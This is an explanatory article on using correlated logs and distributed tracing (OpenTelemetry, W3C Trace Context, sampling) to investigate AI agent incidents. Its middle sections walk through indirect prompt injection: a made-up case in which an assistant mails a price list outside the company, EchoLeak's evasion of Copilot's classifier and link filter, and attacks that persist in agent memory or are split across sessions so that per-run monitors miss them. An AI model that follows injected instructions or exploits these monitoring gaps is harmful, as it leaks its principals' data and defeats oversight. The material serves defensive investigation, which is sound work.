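# Correlated Logging and Distributed Tracing for Diagnosing AI System Incidents

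## The parts of an AI agent system and what each one records

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task by calling tools to search documents, run code or send messages, and reads the results before picking the next step. An agent that looks like one assistant to the user is usually several programs on different machines, often with different owners, and each program records its own work. After an incident, investigators have to put those records together.

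Correlated logging and distributed tracing are the main techniques for linking records from different programs. In correlated logging, every program writes a shared identifier into its records, so that someone can later find everything that belongs to one task. In distributed tracing, each record also names the operation that started the one it describes, which shows cause and effect. Both techniques predate AI agents. In *ExecWeave*, which presents a tool for recording what agents do on a computer, Wong and Chen (2026) credit an earlier system called Dapper with showing that tracing could reconstruct a request's path through a large distributed service with little overhead.

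### Basic terms

A *component* is a part of the system that runs separately and keeps its own *log*, a time-stamped record of its events. A *span* is the record of one operation, with its start, end, attributes (named details, such as the model or tool used) and the operation that caused it. A *trace* is all the spans from one task, linked by cause. A *correlation ID* is an identifier that components pass along so that investigators can find the records of one task.

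OpenTelemetry defines common formats for such records, and many agent-monitoring products build on it. OpenTelemetry's guide *Traces* gives an example with three spans that share a trace ID. The span named "hello" has no parent, and the other two, "hello-greetings" and "hello-salutations", have "hello" as their parent. A program can draw the tree from just the trace ID and parent fields.

*Provenance* is the history of a piece of data or an action: where it came from and what it passed through. A trace may show that an agent opened a document and then sent an email, while provenance would also show that the email address came from that document. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on the subject, does not count order in time as a relation, because one step can follow another without depending on it.

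### One request through seven components

The tianpan.co blog post *The Audit Trail Mismatch* follows a harmless request, "send the Q2 report to my CFO", through a chat interface, an agent runtime, a tool and an email provider. A working agent would also need a model, a way to find the report and a way to identify the CFO, which makes seven components. Ownership varies by company, but a typical arrangement looks like this.

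| Component | What it does with the request | Who typically keeps its log |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | Takes the typed request and shows the reply | The product team |
| Agent runtime | Assembles the model's input, calls the model and carries out the tool calls it asks for | The agent's developers |
| Memory | Supplies facts from earlier sessions, such as the CFO's name | The agent's developers or a supplier |
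| Retrieval service | Finds the report among the company's documents | A search or data team |
| Model service | Takes in the assembled text and returns a reply or a tool call | The model provider, and the customer if it opts to |
| Tool gateway | Receives the tool call and passes it to the right service | The team that runs the tools |
| Outside service | Delivers the email | Another company |

**User interface.** In tianpan.co's example, the chat log holds a turn ID, a session ID, the user's words and the reply shown on the screen. It has no entry for the tool call because the product team designed the log before the assistant could make any. Commercial audit records can contain much more. For its Copilot assistants, Microsoft records which user made a request, when and in which application, the ID of the agent, and references to the files and emails that Copilot opened. For agents that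 customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft stores the transcript separately and puts only its thread ID in the audit log. If an administrator sets the retention period for the text to zero days, there is no stored transcript for that ID to identify.

The **agent runtime** combines the system instructions, the user's message, the remembered facts, the retrieved report and the tool descriptions into the text that the model receives, so it is the natural place to record exactly that text. Whether it does so depends on its configuration. The runtime log in tianpan.co's example includes the full text, along with the chosen tool and its arguments. A runtime that follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* would normally record the agent's name, ID and version, the conversation ID, the data source, the model and the number of tokens (the word fragments in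 which models process text). It would omit the instructions and messages unless a developer had enabled recording them.

**Memory.** A useful memory log would record each read, write and update, and who or what made it. OpenTelemetry predefines eight operation names, including ones for chat, retrieval and tool execution, but none for a memory read or write, so developers have to devise their own. Wang and colleagues point out that if a memory store overwrites an item without keeping the old version, an investigator can only infer that the update took place. For the email request, the log might show that the runtime fetched the CFO's name but not which earlier session supplied it.

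**Retrieval service.** Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a retrieval span records the data source, the number of results the runtime requested and any error. The search query and the list of documents are optional. If the list is recorded, the recommended minimum for each document is an ID and a relevance score, such as "doc_123" and 0.95. A log with only these fields has no copy of the text the agent received, so if someone has edited the document since, an investigator who opens it will see a different version.

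**Model service.** The span for a model call records the model requested, the model that produced the response, the settings, a response ID, the reason the output ended and the token counts. Completely different prompts could produce the same token counts, such as the 100 input and 180 output tokens in OpenTelemetry's example. Providers can log more themselves. AWS lets customers of its model-hosting service log the full request and response for each supported call, but this logging is off by default.

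**Tool gateway.** By default, a tool span records the tool's name and type, an ID for the call and any error. Arguments and results are again optional. Tool logs that predate agents often contain more. The one in tianpan.co's example includes the parameters, the HTTP status (the standard code for success or failure of a web request), the response time and the tool's own correlation ID, which does not appear in the runtime's log. Tool logs tend not to identify the person behind a request. Keycard's *Act as the user who asked* describes ten people's requests reaching a database through one service account (a login that belongs to a program), so the log shows only that account. Diagrid observes that if the agent uses the user's own credentials instead, the log names the user but does not show whether the user or an agent acted. Both vendors have a commercial interest in the problem, but these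 gaps follow directly from how the credentials work.

**Outside service.** The email provider logs a message ID, the recipient, the time of sending and a hash of the attachment (a short fingerprint of the file's contents). It has no record of the user's request or the agent, and it assigns the message a new ID because the tool's software does not forward the earlier ones. In tianpan.co's account, the engineers end up matching the four logs by user and approximate time, with timestamps that drift apart by several hundred milliseconds. The account is an illustration on a personal blog and does not measure how often this happens.

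The most important omission is the text of instructions, inputs and outputs. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing it by default because it is sensitive and often large, which raises storage costs and regulatory problems, and because engineers who need operational data should not necessarily have access to what users wrote. For production systems that need the text, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping it in a separate store with its own access controls and putting a reference on the span, but it has not yet documented a common way to write that reference. Developers who put the text directly on spans may still truncate it, so a log with content capture switched on can lack part of what the model received.

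These conventions are also unsettled. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing software to keep emitting the older version by default. Two products that follow the conventions may therefore record different fields, so an investigator has to find out what each component was configured to record.

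### Three questions about an incident

Investigators use these records to find out whether a component worked, what happened across the system, and whether it was authorised. An action can be unauthorised even when every component worked. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the present CFO, but the agent's memory still holds the previous CFO's name, so the agent sends the report to her. Every component did its job, and with enough effort an engineer could reconstruct the sequence from the stored name to the delivered message. But the user never agreed to send the report to someone who had left.

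Ordinary logs mainly show whether a component worked. According to the survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), programmers usually add statements that log the current stage and any error message, then use these logs to find the root cause of a failure. Spans carry a status for the same purpose. In OpenTelemetry, the default status, "Unset", means that the operation finished without an error. The span for an email sent to the wrong person also gets this status if the email provider accepts the message.

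Investigators have to link the components' records to establish what happened across the system. According to Wang and colleagues, tracing each component separately is not enough, because a failure can spread through retrieval, tools, memory and other agents. Wong and Chen distinguish what an agent's software reported from what the machine observed. A command in a runtime log does not prove that the command ran. The operating system may have recorded a file change, but with nothing to connect it to a particular agent. They consider a wrong connection potentially worse than an admitted gap, because it can attribute one agent's actions to another.

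Neither error codes nor a complete sequence of events will show whether an action was authorised. According to tianpan.co's analysis, an auditor needs three separate facts about each action: what the user requested, how the agent decided to meet the request, and what operation the tool carried out. The auditor also needs to know whose authority the agent was using. For an ordinary application, identifying the program may be enough, since its code determines what it does. Okta, which sells identity software, argues in *An AI agent is not a service app* that an agent raises the harder question of who authorised the action and on whose behalf.

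The trade publication SC Media describes a procedure for tracing an agent's actions back to the human who authorised them. Investigators start with the credential the agent used, find who or what delegated the task to that agent, and repeat the step until they reach the original human authorisation. SC Media suggests that organisations test this by picking an agent credential in active use and checking whether the system can produce the whole chain within two minutes. The procedure also relies on a registry of what each agent may do, and SC Media acknowledges that most organisations lack a sufficiently detailed one.

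SC Media asks only for a *decision trace*, which lists what the agent had available at each step, what it selected and what came back. It does not ask for the model's internal reasoning, which most production systems do not expose. Some systems provide a written rationale, but Wang and colleagues would treat it as a self-report, since a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a remembered item it never mentions.

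### Why agents are harder to trace than web services

Web services already run across many machines and owners, but agents are harder to trace because their paths take shape at run time. In a conventional service, programmers write the possible paths in advance and can place a logging statement at every boundary they care about. According to Wong and Chen, a single request may lead an agent to select tools, delegate work to other agents, issue operating system commands, edit files and contact outside addresses. If one of those tools starts an uninstrumented program, the trace stops there. An agent can also make hundreds of calls within seconds, too many for anyone to reconstruct by hand.

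Text can also serve as both data and instructions. A conventional email service treats the Q2 report as data, and no sentence in the report can change what the service does next. A language model receives the user's request and the report's contents as text in the same input, and it may act on either. An attacker can exploit this through *indirect prompt injection*, which means placing text in a web page, email or document that a model then takes as an instruction. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, add source code and tool results to this list of places, and note that the application's own logic carries the text into the model's input. Because the default settings leave out document text, the logs may omit the sentence that caused an action.

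Finally, memory lets one session affect later ones, but a trace normally covers only one task. If an agent saves a false fact or a planted instruction in March and acts on it in May, the May trace begins with a routine memory read. The explanation is in the March records, which belong to a different task and perhaps a different user. An investigator can find those records only if they still exist and every later write and update preserved the memory item's source.

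## How an attack succeeds while every log is correct

An attacker can get an agent to do something harmful without any component breaking its own rules or writing a false log entry. The example below is made up but follows the same general path as EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025.

Dana, who buys parts for a manufacturer, asks the company's assistant to answer a question from Northway, a supplier, about an order. The retrieval service returns Northway's email and, because it covers the same products, the company's internal price list. The email contains a passage that the model treats as an instruction, which makes this an indirect prompt injection. The model calls the email tool and sends the price list to an address outside the company, but Dana sees only a reply about the order.

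| Component | Log line | Local rule it satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | `09:02:11 msg=4471 from=northway sender_check=pass malware=none action=deliver` | Deliver mail if the sender is genuine and the message has no malware |
| Retrieval service | `09:14:03 query=q88 user=dana results=msg4471,pricelist07 access=ok` | Return only items that the user may read |
| Model service | `09:14:09 response=m302 tokens_in=6120 tokens_out=94 filter=pass finish=tool_call` | Return a response if the content filter finds nothing to block |
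| Tool gateway | `09:14:10 call=t57 tool=send_email account=assistant args=valid allowed=yes` | Accept well-formed calls from accounts that may use the tool |
| Outbound mail | `09:14:12 mail=o9005 from=assistant to=external file_hash=7be1c4 scan=pass status=sent` | Send mail from permitted accounts unless a scan finds card numbers or passwords |

All five entries are accurate. Northway did send the email, Dana is allowed to read the price list, and the assistant is allowed to write to suppliers. An investigator could link the first two entries through the email's number. The last two share an account name, but the assistant uses that account for everyone in the company. Only the timestamps connect the rest, and no entry contains the passage that the model followed.

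### From local rules to a global property

Call one complete run of the system an execution, *e*. Each component *i* writes a log Lᵢ(*e*) and checks a rule Pᵢ on that log alone. The company cares about a property S of the whole execution: no internal document leaves unless an employee asked to send it. In the attack, all five rules hold and S is false. That single case is enough to show that

P₁(L₁(*e*)) and P₂(L₂(*e*)) and … and P₅(L₅(*e*)) do not together imply S(*e*).

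Local rules sometimes guarantee a global property. If the company only wanted to stop messages larger than 20 MB, the outbound mail server could do it alone, because it processes every message and can check its size. S, however, depends on how facts in different places relate: what Dana asked for, where the instruction came from and what went out.

Collecting the five logs in one place would not be enough to identify the attack either. Suppose that on another morning Dana asks the assistant to send Northway the price list because the two companies are preparing a joint bid. The components could write the same five lines, apart from times and identifiers, but this time S is true. Any rule that uses only those lines must treat both mornings alike, so it either blocks Dana's legitimate request or allows the attack. An investigator needs information missing from those lines, such as Dana's request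 in the chat log, to tell the two mornings apart.

### Why information flow is harder still

With the chat log added, a monitor could check many properties of one execution, but it is harder to establish that the supplier's text caused the message.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes policies on individual executions from policies on sets of executions. In the paper, a "trace" is the sequence of states a system passes through, and a *trace property* is a set of permitted traces. For example, one policy is that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. Anyone with the full record of an execution can check this policy by looking for a read followed by a write. The price-list attack breaks the policy, but so does every legitimate email with an attachment.

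A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces. Each set of traces describes everything one system might do, and the hyperproperty contains the systems that a policy allows. The standard example is noninterference, which requires that commands from users with high clearance not affect what users with low clearance observe. An execution is acceptable only if low-clearance users would observe the same thing in another execution without the high-clearance commands.

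Clarkson and Schneider give an example with a secret bit. One program prints 0, 1 or the secret, choosing freely among them. It can print either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. Another program always prints the secret, which violates the policy. If the secret is 1 and a log records that the program printed 1, either program could have produced that log.

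Direct copying is easier to prove. If the hash of the attachment matches the hash of the price list, one execution is enough to show that the document left the company. But to find out whether the passage in the email made the assistant send it, an investigator would have to know what the assistant would have done without the passage, and the logs cover only the execution that included it. The investigator would need to run the task again, probably many times, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

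Every information-flow policy that Clarkson and Schneider examined was a hyperproperty, not a trace property. They do not claim that this holds for all such policies, because no definition of information flow is universally accepted. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025), a survey of the work that followed, states without that reservation that information-flow requirements call for analyzing several executions together.

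### Confused deputies and interaction accidents

Programs were misusing valid permissions long before AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler (a program that translates source code) kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, and staff had given it permission to write to any file there. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file a user named. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the operating system applied its permission rule correctly and let the compiler overwrite it.

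In Hardy's view, the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission over the directory, and it had no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy calls such a program a *confused deputy*.

Dana's assistant is in a similar position. It can read the price list because Dana can, and it can send mail because the company lets it. It used both permissions on the supplier's behalf. The Tymshare user filled in a field intended for a file name, but the supplier's instruction arrived in text that should have been only data.

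Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for one file, and the compiler could write only to that file on the user's behalf. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of what it means for a program to be free from such attacks. They also related this definition to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted input not influence trusted actions.

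Safety engineers reached a related conclusion from accidents that involved no attacker. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes a chemical reactor in England whose programmers were told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all controls unchanged after any fault. Just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, although every component, including the software, had worked as specified.

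Leveson classes the losses of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft in the same way. She calls them *system accidents*, a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow, and the *STPA Primer*, a guide to a hazard-analysis method built on systems theory, calls them *component interaction accidents*. Leveson distinguishes the reliability of a component from safety, which is a property of the whole system. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. More reliable components would not have prevented the reactor accident, and more accurate logs from each component would not have protected the price list. The reactor accident required an unlucky coincidence of timing, but an attacker can arrange the necessary conditions on purpose.

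### Five causes

Five weaknesses can keep component logs from revealing an attack. The price-list case involves three: lost origin, a shared identity, and logs without meaning. The other two, delay and splitting the attack across sessions, would make the case even harder to investigate.

The runtime can lose the origin of content when it combines the user's request, the supplier's email and the price list into one text. The mail system identified the email as external, but the tool gateway receives only a call with a recipient and an attachment. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney report this gap in the logs of the monitoring company Datadog's own agents. Application logs could contain an agent's final call without the prompt, document or tool result that led to it. Datadog sells a product to fill this gap, but the observation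 is consistent with OpenTelemetry's default settings.

When people and programs share a credential, a log that records only the credential can't show which of them acted. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's log is signed and *hash-chained*, with each entry including a hash of the one before so that alterations can be detected. The log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The paper does not identify the sender. Levine and colleagues add that the confusion can start before anyone types a prompt, because a coding agent may use the developer's identity to run code from a project's configuration files as soon as it opens the project.

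An attacker's instruction can remain in an agent's memory or files for weeks before it takes effect, so the session where the harm occurs may contain no suspicious email. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, separates the stored condition from the event that activates it, since different people may supply them. Deleting the email that triggered the damage would leave the stored instruction in place. Matsuoka searched public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found the separate parts of such attacks, but no case that combined them to cause the large-scale destruction he analyses.

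An attacker can also split a harmful goal across several sessions without storing an instruction anywhere. *AGATE* (2026), which presents a defence for agents, describes attacks spread across operations that can each be legitimate, where the order, arguments and authorisation determine whether the combination does harm. Suppose the company lets its assistant quote up to 20 prices in a message, and the supplier collects 100 by obtaining a different 20 in each of five sessions. Investigators could have a perfect trace of every session and find nothing wrong in any of them, because only the combined list is harmful.

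Finally, logs often record the form of an event but not its meaning. The entry "Arguments valid" shows that the recipient field contained an address, but not whether anyone wanted to write to it. In another case from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a log contains a user's confirmation of an email, which the paper accepts as evidence only that the interface logged a confirmation under that user's account. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), a study of securing an agent that operates a computer, warns that without a record of how the agent reached its decision, investigators can hardly distinguish a prompt injection from a harmful mistake by the agent.

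An attack can succeed even when the model refuses to carry it out. Levine and colleagues describe a malicious add-on for the coding agent Claude Code that Datadog's researchers found in circulation and reproduced in a controlled test. The add-on's commands sent out an access credential while the software was still preparing the model's input. The model then refused to run the add-on, so a log of its inputs and outputs would correctly show a refusal even though the credential had already been sent.

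### EchoLeak and a comparable case from 2026

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability that let an outsider take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts. Aim Labs, the research group that found the flaw, had a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which deployed a fix in May. Aim Labs and Microsoft published the details on 11 June. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

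The email read like an ordinary business message and got past Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier. When the user later asked Copilot about internal matters, Copilot retrieved the email alongside internal files and followed its instructions. Copilot's answer included a reference to an outside image whose address contained confidential data, written in a form that the link filter did not remove. The user's software loaded the image automatically, without the user clicking anything. The browser's security policy allowed the request because it went to a Microsoft Teams service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

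Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack and had no logs from it, so one can only infer what each log would have shown:

- The incoming mail log would have shown an external message that passed its checks.
- Copilot's audit record could have listed the attacker's email beside the internal documents. This would have been valuable because the email told Copilot not to mention it in the answer.
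- A stored copy of the answer would have contained the outside address and the data, provided that the company retained the text.
- The company's network log would have shown a request to a permitted Microsoft service.
- The Teams service's log, if it recorded destinations, would have shown the onward request to the attacker's server. Microsoft would hold that log, not the customer.

An investigator would have needed the audit record to connect the email to the answer, and then either the answer itself or the Teams log to connect the answer to the attacker. Reddy and Gujral therefore recommend that organisations keep logs of prompts, sources and outgoing traffic, with privacy protections.

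EchoLeak is only partly an example of correct components producing harm. The classifier missed the kind of attack it was built to catch, and the link filter missed one way of writing a link. Both are defects, although a log entry of "pass" would have accurately recorded each check's result. Retrieval and the browser's list of allowed services worked as specified.

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed a comparable chain called SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) in Copilot's enterprise search. According to The Next Web, a victim who clicked one link on a genuine microsoft.com address could have lost emails, calendar entries and indexed files. Filters that look for suspicious domains were unlikely to flag the link. TechRadar describes three flaws that could do little harm separately. The Next Web gives a base severity score of 6.5 out of 10, while TechRadar gives 10.

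Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a security consultancy, advises investigators to look for sessions in which a user's Copilot accessed email, shared files and the calendar. Finding these sessions requires combining Copilot's interaction records with separate records of mail and file access. The consultancy treats this pattern as the main sign of an attack, but an employee who asks Copilot to prepare for a meeting could produce it too, so it is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove an attack.

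### Were the component rules too weak?

The attack in the price-list example would have failed if the outbound mail server had refused every internal document, so one could object that the company simply wrote poor rules. Safety engineers know this problem. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists ways in which correct software can be unsafe, including requirements that omit some behaviour the system needs.

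A stricter rule on the local records would also stop the joint bid, because the two mornings produced the same records. Hardy had the same problem at Tymshare, where every new permission opened a security hole in some program that had been secure, and every new restriction broke a legitimate program. The last time he wrote out the conditions for a program to open a file, they took fourteen "ands" and "ors".

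The objection is more convincing if the company can also give its components more information. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which an agent has permission for every step but violates a policy on the whole task. In 22 of 60 runs of a calendar task, an agent running the openly available model Qwen3-30B disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to, though each disclosure was permissible by itself. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose still let through 20 failures in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total let through none and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

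If every disclosure passes through one gateway, that gateway can track the total disclosed. The price-list rule would need Dana's request from the chat log and the origin of the instruction from the runtime. A rule that uses both is checking the joined execution, so the better rule works because it is no longer limited to one component's log.

Another kind of leak cannot be detected from a single run without false alarms, however much is known about that run. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, an assistant is allowed to reveal when someone is free but not why they are busy. In one run the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another it is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. The same slots are free in both runs, and either offer is acceptable alone. Only comparing the runs shows that the offer changed with the confidential reason.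 A monitor that sees one run and never raises a false alarm can never raise an alarm here, because each run by itself complies with the policy.

Pandey and colleagues tested this by having nine language models each judge the steps of such runs 30 times. Eight approved everything. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, objected in three of the 30 reviews and in one of 30 harmless controls. When the judges saw both runs together, eight of them caught the leak every time and Llama-4-Maverick caught it 17 times.

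The leaks were synthetic, and the experiment does not measure how often real agents behave this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such leak in 80 trials. The proof covers only detection without false alarms. A company can accept some false alarms, or it can prevent the leak by letting the assistant see which slots are free but not why the others are taken. The price list is an easier case because a whole document leaves the company, and a monitor that follows labelled data can catch it, though it will also stop some legitimate messages. The company could also withhold internal documents whenever the assistant answers outside mail, but then the assistant could not help Dana with the joint bid.

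## Correlation identifiers and trace context

Someone investigating the price-list attack would have only timestamps to connect most of the log lines. With shared identifiers, the investigator would not have to match lines by timestamp, provided every component passes the identifiers on.

### Matching records by time

Suppose a tool gateway handles 20 calls a second and an investigator wants to find the call that followed a particular model response. Clocks on different machines don't match exactly and requests sometimes wait, so she searches from two seconds before the response to two seconds after it. That four-second window contains about 4 × 20 = 80 calls. If she has to match records between components three times, with 80 candidates each time, there are 80³ = 512,000 possible chains.

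A narrower window only helps if the clocks agree. If they can differ by 300 milliseconds in either direction, the window has to span 600 milliseconds, which still includes about 12 calls. A window short enough to contain only one call on average would extend just 25 milliseconds either side, and the clock error could put the right call outside it.

Other fields can narrow the search. If one call in 40 sends an email, filtering for emails cuts the 80 candidates to two. But the logs may lack a field that distinguishes those two. In the price-list example, the tool gateway recorded the same account for every employee.

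Clock errors can also reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. If the mail server's clock is 300 milliseconds slow, its log can show a message leaving before the tool call that sent it.

### From happened-before to OpenTelemetry

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed how to order events without relying on clocks in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). He defined a relation called *happened before*, written *a* → *b*, with three rules:

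- If *a* and *b* occur in the same process and *a* comes first, then *a* → *b*.
- If *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, then *a* → *b*.
- If *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, then *a* → *c*.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other. If *a* happened before *b*, written *a* → *b*, then *a* could have affected *b* but did not necessarily do so.

Lamport also gave each process a counter. A process raises its counter between events and includes the current value in every message, and the receiver moves its own counter past that value. If *a* → *b*, then *a* has the lower number. A lower number does not prove that *a* → *b*, because unrelated events can also have lower numbers. The counters therefore give a consistent order but do not show which events belong to one task.

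X-Trace, which Rodrigo Fonseca and colleagues presented in 2007, attached a task identifier to a request as it passed through programs and network layers. Each program or layer that supported X-Trace reported its own operation and the one before it, so an investigator could build a tree of the operations from the reports. The designers expected requests to cross networks with different owners, so they let each owner decide who could see its reports.

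Google's Dapper, which Benjamin Sigelman and colleagues described in 2010, organised its records into spans and trace trees. Google put most of the tracing code into a few libraries that its programs already shared, so application developers rarely had to add their own. This approach depended on Google controlling those libraries. A company that bought its software from several suppliers could not count on them all using the same format.

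OpenTelemetry began in 2019 as a merger of two competing projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus. According to the Japanese trade publication @IT (2026), OpenTelemetry spared companies from rewriting their tracing code whenever they changed monitoring products. But a request may pass through load balancers, network hardware and hosted services that the developers do not control. Google (2019) describes how it and its partners designed a common HTTP header for such components and took the work to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. W3C has finished version 1 of the resulting standard, Trace Context, and published it as a W3C Recommendation.

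### How programs build a trace

*Trace context* means the identifiers and flags that travel with a request so that the next component can attach its span to the trace. When Dana asks her question about the Northway order, the process goes like this:

1. **Create an identifier.** The user interface receives a request with no trace context. It generates a random trace ID for the task and a span ID for its own operation. Its span has no parent, which makes it the root of the tree.
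2. **Pass it on.** The interface puts both IDs into the request that it sends to the agent runtime.
3. **Open a child span.** The runtime keeps the trace ID, generates a new span ID for its own work and records the interface's span ID as the parent. It sends its own span ID with each request it makes, and the next component repeats the step.
4. **Export the span.** When an operation ends, the component sends the finished span to a collector. This happens separately from the request, so spans can arrive late and in any order.
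5. **Assemble the tree.** The tracing system groups spans by trace ID and connects each one to its parent.

If a component crashes before step 4, its span is missing, but the spans below it still contain its ID, so the tracing system can show that a span is missing and where it belonged. If a component drops the context in step 2, the next component cannot detect that a trace already exists. Dapr, a toolkit for distributed applications, gives a new trace ID to a request that arrives without one, according to its *W3C trace context overview*. This produces two separate trees that both look complete.

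Over HTTP, the context travels in a header named `traceparent`. W3C's draft *Trace Context Level 3* defines the header as four lower-case hexadecimal fields separated by hyphens, such as `00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`.

| Field | Length | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| version | 2 digits (1 byte) | `00` | Identifies the header format |
| trace-id | 32 digits (16 bytes) | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | Identifies the whole trace |
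| parent-id | 16 digits (8 bytes) | `00f067aa0ba902b7` | Identifies the sender's current span |
| trace-flags | 2 digits (1 byte) | `01` | Carries yes-or-no settings, including whether the sender may have recorded the trace |

The whole header is 55 characters long. As http.dev explains, the trace ID stays the same throughout the request while the parent ID changes at each hop. An all-zero ID is invalid, according to HexDocs' *Otel.Propagator.TextMap.TraceContext*, which documents a library that implements the header.

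Random trace IDs are long enough that programs can generate them independently. If a company generates a billion IDs, the chance that any two match is about (10⁹)² ÷ (2 × 2¹²⁸), or roughly one in 7 × 10²⁰. Programs can also write the trace ID into ordinary log lines, where it serves as a correlation ID for records that are not spans.

### Parent links, span links and baggage

A span has at most one parent, but an operation can have several causes. If an agent writes a summary from the work of three other agents, choosing one agent's span as the parent would hide the other two. OpenTelemetry therefore provides *span links*, which connect a span to any number of other spans, including spans in different traces.

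*Baggage* consists of named values that travel with the trace context, such as `department=purchasing`. A later component can read these values even if the components in between do not use them. The values do not automatically appear in spans, so a developer has to copy any that investigators will need into the spans. Baggage can also travel to outside services with the request, so it is a poor place for confidential information. Each component can alter the values, so baggage alone cannot prove who authorised an action.

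A separate header, `tracestate`, holds data that particular tracing products need. Investigators can usually connect the spans without it.

### Keeping some traces and discarding others

Storing every span can be expensive, so companies often keep only a sample. How they choose the sample determines whether the spans they keep form complete traces.

Suppose four services each keep 10% of their records and choose them independently. The chance that all four keep their records of the same task is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or 0.01%. If the first service decides whether to record the task and the others follow its decision, the system keeps a complete trace 10% of the time. For one million tasks, with one record per service, the results are:

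| | Independent choices | One shared choice |
|---|---|---|
| Records kept | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Complete traces | 100 | 100,000 |
| Partial traces | 343,800 | 0 |
| Tasks with no record | 656,100 | 900,000 |

Both methods use the same amount of storage. If each service decided independently which records to keep, it would have to keep about 56% of them to obtain complete traces for 10% of tasks.

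The sampled flag in `traceparent` carries the shared sampling decision. Services can also calculate the same decision from the trace ID. Dapper used this method to reduce its data further after collection. It converted each trace ID to a number between 0 and 1 and kept the span if the number was below a threshold, so it kept or discarded all of a trace's spans together.

Sampling works better for diagnosing performance problems than for investigating attacks. Dapper's first production version recorded about one trace in 1,024, which was enough for busy services because any important pattern would recur. An attack may happen only once, and a 10% sample shared across services would miss it nine times in ten. An attacker would have to repeat it 22 times for investigators to have a 90% chance of capturing at least one complete trace.

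A company can instead decide whether to keep a trace after it has finished, which is called *tail sampling*. A common rule keeps traces with errors or long delays. The price-list attack had neither, so this rule would treat it as an ordinary task. A rule that keeps every trace containing an outgoing email would keep the attack's trace. However, the collector has to hold all of a trace's spans until the trace finishes, which is harder when an agent works for hours.

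### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

The trace context header format is a settled standard, but the field names inside an AI span are not. An investigator uses trace context to connect two spans and the naming conventions to interpret what each span recorded.

Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists the changes that OpenTelemetry made before it moved these conventions to their own repository. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search across old and new records has to include both fields. Version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to call tools. Version 1.40 added the first standard retrieval span. Version 1.41 divided the span for invoking an agent into client and internal forms. OpenTelemetry makes a similar distinction for models, using the client form for a call to a separate service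 and the internal form for a model running in the same process.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* lists additional conventions for Anthropic, Azure AI Inference, AWS Bedrock and OpenAI. Spans from different providers may therefore contain different details, even if they all follow the conventions.

Conventions have no effect until someone writes code that produces the spans. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) states that this takes substantial engineering time for each new AI framework. Developers have to find where to instrument the framework's code, map its operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. The project has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

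### Passing context between agents and tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies the messages through which an AI application discovers and calls tools. The application's side of the connection is the client, and the program that offers the tools is the server. Some servers run on the user's computer and exchange messages with the client through standard input and output. These connections have no HTTP headers, so MCP carries trace context in a message field named `_meta`.

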